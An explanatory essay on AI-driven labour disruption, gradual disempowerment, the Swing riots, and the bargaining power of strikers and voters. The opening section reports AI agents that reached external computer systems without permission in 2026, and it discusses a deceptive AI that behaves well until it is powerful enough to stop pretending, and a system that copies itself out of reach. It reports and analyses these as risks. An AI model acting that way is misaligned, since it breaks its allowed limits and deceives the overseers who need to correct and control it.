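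### Warnings from AI agents

In 2026, AI agents at more than one company reached external computer systems without permission, at a time when people could still shut them down. These incidents are some evidence against the fear that there will be no warning. Sterri and Skjelbred, who trace this fear partly to Yudkowsky, describe how an AI with dangerous goals might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so people would never see a smaller failure first.

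The warning is limited because an AI caught breaking into computers probably isn't the kind that waits for its chance. People may learn from such incidents how to control careless systems but not deceptive ones. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that companies can dismiss a small accident as a technical fault they can fix, while an accident too serious to dismiss might come too late to act on. The 2026 incidents led some companies to pause work, but voters that autumn mostly demanded limits on data centres, not on AI agents.

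### Which comes first?

Visible disruption (D), the point of no return (P) and AI control of production (C) could happen in six different orders. The table combines the three in which control comes before visible disruption, because people would be in much the same position in all of them.

| Order | What people could do once they noticed |
|---|---|
| D, P, C | Stop or redirect AI, if they acted before P |
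| D, C, P | Stop or redirect AI before C; afterwards, only at an unbearable cost |
| P, D, C | Strike, win compensation and slow automation, but probably not remove the main danger |
| C before D | Very little without unbearable losses |

The third row may be the most deceptive because people would still seem to have plenty of power. Strikes would still stop factories, politicians would still compete for angry voters, and people might win shorter hours or a tax on AI companies. Those victories wouldn't make people safe if a dangerous system had already copied itself beyond anyone's reach, or if its supporters had already captured the government. But if the point of no return was only a temporary loss of political will, public anger might still reverse it.

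If the public alarm of 2026 counts as visible disruption, D has probably come first, since there is no good evidence that people have already lost the ability to control AI. If only mass job losses count, the third order is still a serious possibility, because AI research could speed up greatly while most firms are still working out how to use the previous year's models.

Governments could reduce that danger by responding to changes inside AI companies before those changes affect the public. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could share these figures without revealing how their models work. If the figures showed research starting to accelerate by itself, a government could respond without waiting for unemployment to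 rise.

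## What could happen between disruption and control?

Even a long window would help little if people did nothing with it. Kulveit and colleagues think people may do very little, because firms, governments and culture could drift away from human interests in steps that each look reasonable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out conflict. He expects people who feel threatened by AI to organise, and people who depend on it to organise against them. The history of English textile workers and farm labourers, who broke machines on a large scale two centuries ago, partly supports both accounts.

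### How drift would work

Kulveit and colleagues think people influence large institutions both through deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and by being needed. For example, a government that wants skilled taxpayers will pay for schools even if its ministers care nothing about children. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

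Competition would push firms to rely less on people. If one insurer has staff check every decision its AI makes and a rival doesn't, the rival will be faster and cheaper. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few such costs for AI. Expecting to automate a job speeds up its automation, because firms stop training people for it and students stop choosing it. A few years later, firms may have to automate the job because too few people can do it.

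Workers might not object at first, because their pay could rise. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages grow while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before AI has taken over all of it. In that case, workers would be doing unusually well shortly before they lost most of their income.

Culture could drift in a similar way. Harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas that have no human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour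 in another company's model. The harm was small in that case, but people who get their news, advice and company from AI may find it harder to organise against AI, especially if a government or an AI company controls what the systems tell them.

### From lost jobs to a state that needs people less

Suppose firms replace most of a country's accountants with AI. The government loses their income tax and some sales tax, and it pays more in benefits. AI companies make larger profits, which the government taxes. The budget may balance again, perhaps comfortably. But the former accountants now depend on a government that relies on data centres and their owners for money.

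This changes which spending pays for itself. Imagine that training a student costs the state £20,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by £100,000, of which the state collects 30% in tax. The state gets back £30,000 and gains £10,000. If AI reduces the rise in her earnings to £40,000, the state gets back only £12,000 and loses £8,000. If the same £20,000 spent on a power line to a data centre brought in £25,000 of tax, a finance minister could prefer the power line without having anything against students. (The figures are invented.)

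A government has to keep its police and army reasonably content, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. With AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, it would need fewer people to obey its orders and might be able to break up protests before they grew. Elections could continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring voters between them.

Redistribution solves the problem of lost wages by making people depend on the state's goodwill, just as the state has less reason to show any. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". Companies can also use their profits to weaken the public's defences, as tobacco firms did for decades by influencing both legislation and attitudes to smoking. People might notice the process and try to stop it, using the state to protect their incomes or public opinion to protect the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of these defences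 would be under similar pressure.

Some historical evidence supports a link between a state's needs and its behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues note that South Korea and Taiwan invested heavily in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later. Rentier states, by contrast, live off oil or other resources, so they can do without taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

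Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies would also have strong institutions before the AI money arrived, which is somewhat reassuring. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army. No country has yet been able to do without both its citizens' taxes and their labour, so there is no historical evidence on whether democratic institutions would survive if one could.

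The steps also take time. Tax revenue from wages could fall years before a government could automate its police, particularly if robots develop slowly. During those years, people would have a clear grievance, and the government would still depend on human police officers to contain any unrest. Kulveit and colleagues say little about what people would do then, and Jedlička's criticism is most useful on this point.

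### Why Jedlička expects conflict

Jedlička criticises two accounts of gradual catastrophe, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, because in both, feedback only makes matters worse. He thinks societies also produce negative feedback, meaning reactions that slow or reverse a change.

The response to AI will depend on what people believe about it. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a firm that blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway could help start a movement against AI.

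Beliefs have larger effects once people organise around them. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and owners, and his prediction gave political movements ideas to fight for and against. Jedlička sees the beginnings of something similar in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which writers demanded rules on AI. He expects displaced professionals to be better at organising than most workers replaced by earlier machines.

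Jedlička imagines other people organising to defend AI. This bloc of "AI-loyalists" would include AI entrepreneurs, their employees, and workers at the service and infrastructure firms that depend on them. People who have grown attached to AI companions might also join. Their opponents would be "anti-AI radicals", who know the technology mainly through lost jobs, exclusion or a loss of autonomy, and who would see the loyalists as political enemies. He thinks a radical bloc is more likely to form if governments do little to share the gains from AI.

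The blocs need not divide rich from poor. An electrician who earns good money building data centres might side with the AI companies, while a lawyer whose firm has stopped hiring might oppose them. The electrician could change sides when the construction work ended.

Jedlička also expects early decisions to have lasting effects, which he calls lock-in. British railway companies fought over how far apart to lay their rails until an Act of Parliament set a standard in 1846. The United States used more than twenty widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them to prevail. Decisions about whether companies publish their models, or which rules they build into them, might be equally hard to reverse. But lock-in could hinder resistance as well as help it. A country that had rebuilt its hospitals around AI would find it hard to go back, which is close to what Kulveit and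 colleagues fear.

Countries would also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union may absorb job losses better because of its social insurance and workers' rights, and that China's government can control both how firms use AI and what the public hears about it. The United States relies more on voluntary rules. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. They could reply that a cautious country may give up its caution to avoid falling behind its rivals. How much these differences matter depends on how quickly restricting AI harms a country. A country might accept slightly slower growth for decades, but probably not a military disadvantage.

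### A rupture caused by expectation

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far or so fast that it transforms the world. Jedlička proposes a separate "social singularity", a break in social life that happens because people expect the technological one. The reaction has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation don't qualify.

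The social singularity could therefore come first and even prevent the technological one, which would make the forecast self-defeating. It could also fail, with people ignoring the warnings and the technology arriving anyway. If it succeeded, the window would open before AI had eliminated many jobs, giving people more usable time than if they waited for unemployment to rise.

The limits American voters placed on data centres in November 2026 don't meet Jedlička's definition, because most opponents seemed to have local worries. The definition would cover a treaty that stopped companies from training larger models because people feared those models.

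Jedlička's theory is hard to test because almost any course of events could fit it. He says that his mechanisms may take years or decades, that society might drift for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. All of this is plausible, but he acknowledges that he hasn't worked out when each mechanism would become decisive.

Expectations can also make people give up. Sterri and Skjelbred describe "anticipatory helplessness", in which workers see no point in retraining because they expect AI to soon do the next job too. Someone in that state might join a protest, but might equally stop looking for work and following politics. Whether people revolt or give up probably depends on whether they think resistance can succeed.

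### What the machine-breakers achieved

In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile industry went on mechanising. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

The data are much better for the Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Farm labourers had traditionally earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties between 1830 and 1832, including arson, looting and attacks on officials.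 Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

To test whether the machines caused the unrest, Caprettini and Voth identified threshing machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from agricultural surveys, then matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

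This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, or something else might have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. These parishes also had fewer riots. Before 1830 they had no less unrest than others, which strengthens the case that the machines caused the difference.

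The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method gives an estimate of 6.4 to 6.6 more riots for each extra machine, while a simple comparison gives less than 0.4. The larger estimate can't be literally right, because the roughly 600 machines in the data would then have caused about 3,800 riots, more than the total number of riots. It is probably too high because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had an advertisement mentioning one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

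The riots had other causes besides the machines. The harvest had been poor, revolutions had broken out in France and Belgium, and many labourers had lost the right to graze animals on common land. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that "the forest has to be dry". The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. The link was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, probably because labourers there could leave for other work.

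The violence itself didn't last. Soldiers put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, few of which were carried out. *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?* reports that the historians Hobsbawm and Rudé counted only twelve more fires, five riots and six destroyed machines in four south-eastern counties from Christmas 1830 to the end of 1831.

The riots did have longer-term effects. Many farmers put their machines away to placate the labourers. In an earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Voth and Caprettini reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. This finding is missing from the published article's abstract, so it deserves less confidence than the link between machines and riots.

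The riots also affected the campaign for the Great Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote and redistributed seats in Parliament. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They found that voters who had experienced the violence at first hand became more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. Their later study of how members of Parliament voted in March 1831, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), gives more credit to peaceful campaigning and mass support. It found that unrest in towns had some influence on the members, but it detected no influence from unrest in the countryside.

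These findings are compatible because members of Parliament voted in March, before the general election. The riots may have frightened voters without moving the politicians already in office.

| What the Swing riots changed | How long it lasted | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public order | Mostly a matter of months | Strong |
| Farmers' use of threshing machines | Unclear | Moderate |
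| Invention and new technology in the affected areas | Decades | Weak |
| Support for parliamentary reform | Helped to produce a permanent change | Moderate, with peaceful campaigning also important |

Any change the rioting farm labourers helped to bring about mainly benefited wealthier people at first. The 1832 reform generally didn't give farm labourers the vote, and most had to wait until 1884.

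### Would AI provoke a similar revolt?

The Swing riots are evidence that people would not quietly accept the loss of their livelihoods. Poor labourers with no vote and no national union spread a revolt across most of England within months. Winter unemployment differed by only about two percentage points between places with and without machines, which is close to the rise in unemployment that Free Systems suggests could start a backlash against AI. But English labourers had much less to fall back on than most workers have today.

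But about 86% of parishes had no riot, and even among those with a recorded threshing machine, almost three-quarters had none. The threshing machine was also an unusually good target for anger. It stood in a local farmer's barn, everyone could see whose work it did, and it took away a whole season's income. AI's effect on hiring is much harder to see, and the system responsible may run in a data centre hundreds of miles away.

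The effect of nearby towns suggests that serious unrest might peak later in the window. If robots lag behind office software, people who lose office jobs could still move into construction or care work, much as farm labourers moved to factories. That would weaken protest near the start. As machines learned physical work too, there would be fewer jobs to move to and people would probably become angrier. But by then AI would depend less on human labour, so unrest would have less chance of succeeding.

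A revolt can also change policy by frightening a government into concessions. Aidt, Leon and colleagues found this pattern in Britain in 1832, in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa (*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*). The threat has to be credible, and governments have always faced the possibility that human soldiers would refuse to suppress a large enough rising. Automated security forces would make such a refusal less likely.

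Jedlička therefore seems closer to the truth about the early part of the window, and Kulveit and colleagues about the later part. People will probably resist if AI takes their livelihoods quickly. Their resistance may not last unless they turn it into laws and institutions while governments still need their citizens.

### How turmoil could make things worse

Resistance could also add to the danger. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the rapid job losses their strategy relies on could multiply other risks in at least three ways.

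The first is deliberate misuse of AI, for instance to make a biological weapon. A rough way to count the people who might do this is

potential attackers = people with the necessary skills × share willing to use them

As an invented example, if two million people had the skills to carry out an attack and one in a million was willing, there would be two potential attackers. If unemployment made these experts three times as likely to be willing, there would be six. But if AI gave 200 million people the skills, there would be 200, even if people were no more willing than before. This example suggests that unemployed experts matter most while an attack still requires expertise. Once AI can supply that expertise, the number of people with access to capable AI would matter more.

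Sterri and Skjelbred cite Benmelech and colleagues (2012) and Urdal (2006) to support the link between unemployment and atrocities. The first study is about suicide terrorism and the second is about unusually large young generations. They may support a general connection between hardship and political violence, but neither is about professionals who lose their jobs to software, and making a virus requires different skills from carrying out a suicide attack. The step from unemployment to AI misuse remains a reasonable guess.

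The second danger is an authoritarian backlash. Frightened voters might choose a leader who promises order and blames foreigners, which would make an international agreement on AI harder to reach. Such a leader might also want to automate the police, so turmoil could speed up the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sterri and Skjelbred cite Ballard-Rosa and colleagues (2017) and King and colleagues (2008) for this danger, but neither is in their reference list, which makes the claim harder to check.

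Finally, instability at home could increase tension between countries, and with it the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The source for this claim, Caldara and Iacoviello's *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022), studies how to measure such tension and doesn't establish that automation would cause it. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more direct route in which countries race to build AI, relations deteriorate, and some minor event starts a war. The race could begin without mass unemployment, but unemployment could make the situation worse if a government hoped to distract its voters with a foreign enemy.

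Chin calls political instability after mass unemployment a second-order risk, meaning an unintended consequence of an earlier effect. Companies that test an AI model for dangerous abilities could easily miss this risk, because the model might work as intended. Any precautions would have to come from the governments and employers who decide how quickly to replace workers and what happens to them afterwards.

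Turmoil could delay the point of no return or bring it forward. It might create the political will to restrain AI while people still can, or bring to power a government that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. The Swing riots had milder versions of both effects. Voters elected reformers, and in the same decade the reformers gave towns new police forces.

### Five courses the window could take

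The interval could follow several courses, and each would probably have early signs.

| Course | What happens | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | People who lose work find new jobs or a secure income, and keep their political influence | Young people shut out of exposed occupations find other work at similar pay |
| Restriction | Governments limit which AI systems companies may build or use | Laws begin to cover the training and use of AI as well as the sites of data centres |
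| Concentrated power | A government, company or small group uses AI to stop depending on everyone else | AI replaces police officers, soldiers or officials who could have refused an order |
| International conflict | Rivalry over AI or turmoil at home leads to sabotage or war | Governments start planning attacks on rivals' chip factories and data centres |
| Drift | Institutions gradually stop responding to people, without any obvious crisis | AI makes more of the important decisions while the economy grows and voters stay calm |

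The courses can overlap. A law that restricts AI companies might concentrate power by leaving the government with the only powerful systems. One country might adjust well while another broke down, and refugees or a trade war could then spread the trouble to the first. A quiet period might also end abruptly. Chin compares gradual loss of control with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion. Traders had spent years handing their work to algorithms before those algorithms interacted so badly.

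Adjustment and drift would be the hardest to tell apart, because people could be prosperous in both. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. These figures would be more informative than wages, which in their model rise for a while before they collapse. A finance ministry could also estimate each year how much revenue it would lose if households stopped earning.

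## What power do workers and voters have, and how long does it last?

Workers can pressure anyone who loses money when they stop work, including the companies that use or build AI. Between 2023 and 2026 they used this power to limit how some employers use AI, but no strike restricted its development. Voters may keep their power longer, because people without jobs can still vote a government out.

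### What a strike costs the employer

The power of a strike depends mainly on how much output the employer loses:

strike power = 1 − (output during the strike ÷ normal output)

The table follows an invented port as it automates, with output in containers a day.

| Stage | Workers | Normal output | Output during a strike | Loss | Containers lost per striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little automation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
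| Partial automation | 400 | 1,500 | 600 | 60% | 2.25 |
| Extensive automation | 100 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 25% | 5 |

Suppose the port spends 70% of its normal income on debt, rent and electricity. If a strike cuts output by 60%, the port takes in only 40% of its normal income and loses money every day, so it has to settle fairly soon. If a strike cuts output by 25%, the port still takes in 75%, which covers those bills, and it doesn't have to pay the strikers, so it could hold out for months. The workforce can therefore lose most of its bargaining power while a quarter of the output still depends on it.

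Each remaining worker, however, accounts for five times as much lost output as before. The port has good reason to pay these workers well, but 100 workers are also much easier to replace than 1,000.

The loss also depends on how long the strike lasts. Cranes that can run unattended for a week may break down by the second month, so the loss could rise well above 25% if the strikers can afford to stay out that long. A short strike may cost less than the table shows, because the port can work through some of the backlog afterwards.

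### When a few workers are indispensable

Suppose instead that the port automates everything except crane repairs, which only 20 technicians can do. If the cranes jam within days of a walkout, the loss goes back up to nearly 100%. Those 20 technicians would have more power than any 20 dockers had before automation.

Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) explains this kind of power with the example of plasterers on a building site. A small group of workers can raise its pay most easily when nobody can replace its work, customers will pay more for the finished product, its wages are a small part of the total cost, and the others involved will accept less to keep the job going. The crane technicians would meet at least the first and third conditions.

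Under Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. He named the theory after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product needs every step to go right, so its chance of success is the chances for each step multiplied together. Suppose a product takes twenty steps, and a person always does the last one correctly. If the other nineteen each work 90% of the time, about 14% of products come out right. If AI raises each of those steps to 99%, about 83% do, and a walkout by the person doing the last step prevents about six times as many working products from being made.

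Workers at Samsung, the world's largest maker of memory chips, showed how much such a position can be worth. Their union planned to strike from 21 May to 7 June 2026, during a chip shortage caused largely by demand for AI. The union wanted 15% of operating profit for bonuses and an end to the cap on bonuses, according to Business Standard's *Samsung reaches tentative labour union deal, averting crippling strike*. Its leader had said that an 18-day strike would cost Samsung 18 trillion won in operating profit, according to Kwon's *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"* (2026). That is about 15 million won a day for each member eligible to vote on the deal, or roughly 35 times Samsung's average daily pay in 2025. The union had a strong incentive to give a high figure, but even half that loss would be a powerful threat.

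Samsung settled the day before the strike was due to start. The Korea Herald's *Samsung seals strike-averting wage deal amid bonus backlash* reports that the company agreed to put 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit into a special bonus. The average chip worker stood to get about $340,000, according to Jacobs's *Samsung averts strike with $340,000 bonuses for semiconductor workers*.

The chip workers used their power to get a share of the AI boom, and slowing it would have cost them money. The deal also divided the staff. Some memory workers could receive 600 million won, while phone and television workers could receive about 6 million. Only 21% of voters in a smaller union of non-chip staff supported the deal. Within weeks, the largest union had lost so many members that it reportedly no longer represented a majority (Fan, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus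 talks*, 2026).

Bottleneck workers also give their employer a strong reason to replace them. A robot that could repair cranes would be worth far more to the port than 20 salaries, because it would end the threat of a shutdown. How long a bottleneck lasts therefore depends on how hard the task is to automate. Timothy B. Lee argues that someone has to be on site for the last 1% of many jobs. If he is right, some bottlenecks could last for decades.

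### What disputes over AI have won

Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023, in the first big strike in which generative AI was a central issue. *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles* (Coyle, 2023) describes what they won. Studios may not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, credit it as a writer or force writers to use it, and they must disclose when material they give writers was generated by AI. But the media executive Barry Diller said that the AI terms "protected nothing from no one", and the contract did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they own.

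The terms have lasted, so that judgment was too harsh. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept all of them in its 2026 contract, which members ratified in April (WGA, 2026) without another strike. According to the WGA's summary, studios must now also tell the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can ask to discuss payment, but it can't refuse permission.

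American dockworkers got more from a much shorter strike. In October 2024, 45,000 of them walked out for three days, which stopped about half of the country's container trade and caused delays that took weeks to clear, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*. They returned to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, with automation still to be settled by January. *U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers* (Wiseman, 2025) reports that economists expected a second strike to start damaging the economy if it lasted much more than a week. Donald Trump, then about to take office, had also backed the union against further automation.

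The dockworkers' contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment until 30 September 2030 (Supply Chain Dive, 2025). "Fully automated" means without any human interaction, so a port could still install machines that need far fewer people. Wiseman's source said that ports would have to hire workers when they introduced new technology, which reduces this risk. The ban also protects the dockworkers' bargaining power, because a port that must keep workers will still lose output when they strike.

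Workers at the carmaker Hyundai tried to stop robots before they arrived. In January 2026, their union in South Korea declared that "not a single robot can enter the production floor" without its agreement, as Lee Su-jeong reports in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines* (2026). The union calculated that three workers covering one post around the clock cost 300 million won a year, while a robot, once bought, would cost only its maintenance. In June, 92% voted to authorise a strike, according to *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026). More than 40,000 people then stopped work at Hyundai's three main Korean plants, in what 24 Chasa's *Голяма стачка в Hyundai* calls the first general strike there in ten years. The strikers also wanted higher pay and a later retirement age.

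Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026) reports that Hyundai and the union settled in August. But even a complete veto over robots in Korea would not have stopped Hyundai from using them elsewhere. The company plans to start using its Atlas humanoid robot at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028, and to raise the plant's capacity from 300,000 to 500,000 cars a year by then.

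Public employees and hospital staff have also won protections against AI. In October 2026, 94.1% of voting city workers in Oakland, California, backed a strike, and the city then agreed to retrain or reassign people whose jobs AI threatens, according to newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*. Nearly 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in January 2026. According to the Workers Revolutionary Party's *New York nurses win after 41 days of strike action!*, those who stayed out longest returned after 41 days, having won a raise of over 12% and their first contractual safeguards against AI.

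| Dispute | Time on strike | Terms on AI or automation | What they restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | 148 days | Studios can't use AI to write scripts or make writers use it | Use in one industry |
| US dockworkers, 2024–25 | 3 days | No fully automated terminals or equipment until late 2030 | Use in one industry |
| New York nurses, 2026 | Up to 41 days | Safeguards for staff | Use by some hospitals |
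| Samsung, 2026 | None | None, but chip workers get a share of profits | Neither use nor development |
| Oakland city workers, 2026 | None | Retraining or reassignment instead of dismissal | Dismissals by one employer |

Clerical and technical staff at Yale University were still negotiating a contract in October 2026, after 14 months of talks, when they held a large rally. They accuse the university of introducing a $150 million AI tool without the 90 days' notice it owed them, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026). One worker said AI tools wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled the clerical work. If that is typical, Yale would have trouble relying on AI during a strike, but a better model could fix this.

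None of these contracts restricts what AI companies may develop, partly because employers can only give up what they control. A film studio can agree not to use AI for scripts, but it has no control over whether OpenAI builds a better AI scriptwriter. The contracts also expire. The port and film agreements run until 2030, when each union will have to bargain again with whatever strike power it has left.

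### Which workers could stop AI?

Strikers could restrict AI development only by stopping something that AI companies need. Some groups of workers are much more able to do this than others.

| Workers | What a walkout could halt | What limits their power |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff | Payroll, permits, customer service and administration | AI can already do some of the work |
| Chip factory staff | Supply of new chips | AI keeps running on the chips it has |
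| Power station and grid staff | Electricity, including for data centres, as faults build up | Homes and hospitals lose power too, so governments may ban the strike |
| Transport workers | Deliveries of food, fuel and machine parts | Governments intervene quickly, and vehicles may come to drive themselves |

Only electricity workers could shut down AI systems that are already running, and they would have to cut off their neighbours' electricity too or find a way to target data centres. Chip workers could slow AI's growth. If the number of AI chips in the world were steady and each chip lasted five years, the number would fall by about a fifth in a year without new ones.

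The workers with the strongest motive to restrict AI through strikes are mostly not the ones with the most power to do so. Office staff are likely to lose work first but have the least ability to stop production. Chip workers have much more power, but the AI boom is making some of them rich. They might come to support restrictions once robots threatened their own jobs, but by then strikes would cost their employers less.

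Engineers and researchers at AI companies could stop development more directly than anyone else. Their power may disappear early, because their employers are trying to automate AI research before most other work. *Missing AI Leadership on Labor Policy* (Masiello, 2023) noted that technology companies' staff generally weren't unionised, which left few of them in a position to use this power.

### Voters and the intelligence curse

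People who lose their jobs can't strike, but their votes count as much as before. It is unclear whether governments would still respond to votes if they no longer needed people's work.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse*, fear that governments would stop looking after people they no longer needed. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think governments look after people partly because they need them. Advanced AI, they argue, would resemble oil in that it would take a lot of capital to develop, a few organisations would control it, and it would produce income without needing many workers. People would bring in little tax or profit, so their influence would rest on their ability to threaten a ruler's hold on power, for example by voting. A country that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind rivals that didn't.

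One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI profits came to supply a similarly large share, governments would have less financial reason to care about the rest of the population.

Research on oil states gives this argument qualified support. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarises a large literature holding that oil makes autocracy, weak bureaucracy, civil war and slow growth more likely. But the effects vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. In each country, resource income was slightly above $8,000 per person and one autocrat held power for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell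 from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how threatened the rulers felt. Rulers who feared a revolt spent money on public services to win support, and those who felt safe kept it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from governments with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising. Their doubt seems reasonable once a government has those systems, but that would happen late in the window.

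Institutions also matter, particularly if they exist before the money arrives. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005) find that resource booms make power more valuable and give politicians more to spend on winning elections, but the overall effect depends on whether institutions hold politicians to account. In the model in Wiens's *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (2013), leaders who are already unconstrained have little incentive to accept new limits once resource income supports them. Applied to AI, this suggests that voters should secure limits on government while it still depends on their taxes.

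The comparison with oil is imperfect because AI income would go first to private companies, and the government would have to tax it. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* cites a definition of a rentier state as one where foreigners pay the rents, the money goes directly to the state and few people help to produce it. A government that relied on taxing AI companies might still need to please them, rather than workers or voters, because they could threaten to move, much as workers can threaten to strike.

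### Do people need to work to have power?

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political power without working. Most don't work, but governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and are afraid to cut their benefits. Under Britain's "triple lock", the government promises to raise the state pension each year in line with prices or earnings, or by 2.5%, whichever is highest. Pensioners have this influence because they vote in large numbers, they have a legal claim to the money, and younger voters expect to grow old. People who lost their jobs to AI might gain similar support from workers who expected to lose theirs next.

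This is a strong reply to the claim that governments ignore anyone who brings in no money, but it is a weaker guide to a world where almost nobody works. Pensioners live among workers whose taxes fund the state, and human police and officials carry out its laws. *Resources and Responsiveness* describes citizens' power as the ability to withhold financial, electoral or military support from a government. Pensioners rely mostly on their votes, but other citizens can still withhold money or military support if a government ignores an election. If AI replaced taxpayers and soldiers, voters would lose that protection.

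Votes should therefore remain useful after strikes have lost most of their force, provided that courts and officials still enforce election results. But they can be slow to produce a law. In 2023 the Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, persuaded California's legislators to pass a bill requiring a human driver in self-driving lorries, but the governor vetoed it, as Masiello describes. In November 2026 American voters limited data centres more directly through ballot measures, without waiting for AI to raise unemployment.

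Protests may help turn anger into votes. Weinberg's *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?* cites an estimate that a wave of liberal protests in a congressional district raises the Democratic candidate's share of the vote by 2% and cuts the Republican's by 6%. Conservative protests have the reverse effect. Protests against AI might draw people from both parties, so it is unclear which candidates would gain.

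### Could workers act together across borders?

Dockworkers have made the most serious attempt to coordinate internationally against automation. In November 2025, about a thousand delegates met in Lisbon and created an alliance to resist it. They pledged selective action against companies that invest in machines over workers, according to *Global Union Dockworkers Sign Historic “Lisbon Summit Resolution”* (2025) by the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union behind the American port strike. Barakat's *Global Maritime Alliance launches action against port automation* reports that unions from more than 60 countries signed the resolution.

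Docks are unusually well suited to cross-border labor action. A ship that loads in one country has to unload in another, and a few large companies run ports around the world, so dockers in Rotterdam could hurt a company that automated a port in Brazil. But a pledge is easy to make, and the alliance's strength will be unproven until dockers in one country give up wages to protect jobs in another. The law may also stop them. US unions, for example, mostly can't strike in support of workers at another company.

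Amazon's workers have more experience of acting on the same day. In November 2026, they and their supporters planned strikes and protests in more than 20 countries, according to Engadget's *Amazon workers around the world plan strikes and protests on Black Friday*. It was the seventh year of their campaign over pay, conditions and union rights. Yet Amazon's first union contract in North America was set by an arbitrator in British Columbia, after the province's labour board ordered arbitration. Amazon opposed the process and has threatened to go to court. Seven years of global action haven't made one company bargain willingly, so an international strike for a ban on AI research seems a long way off.

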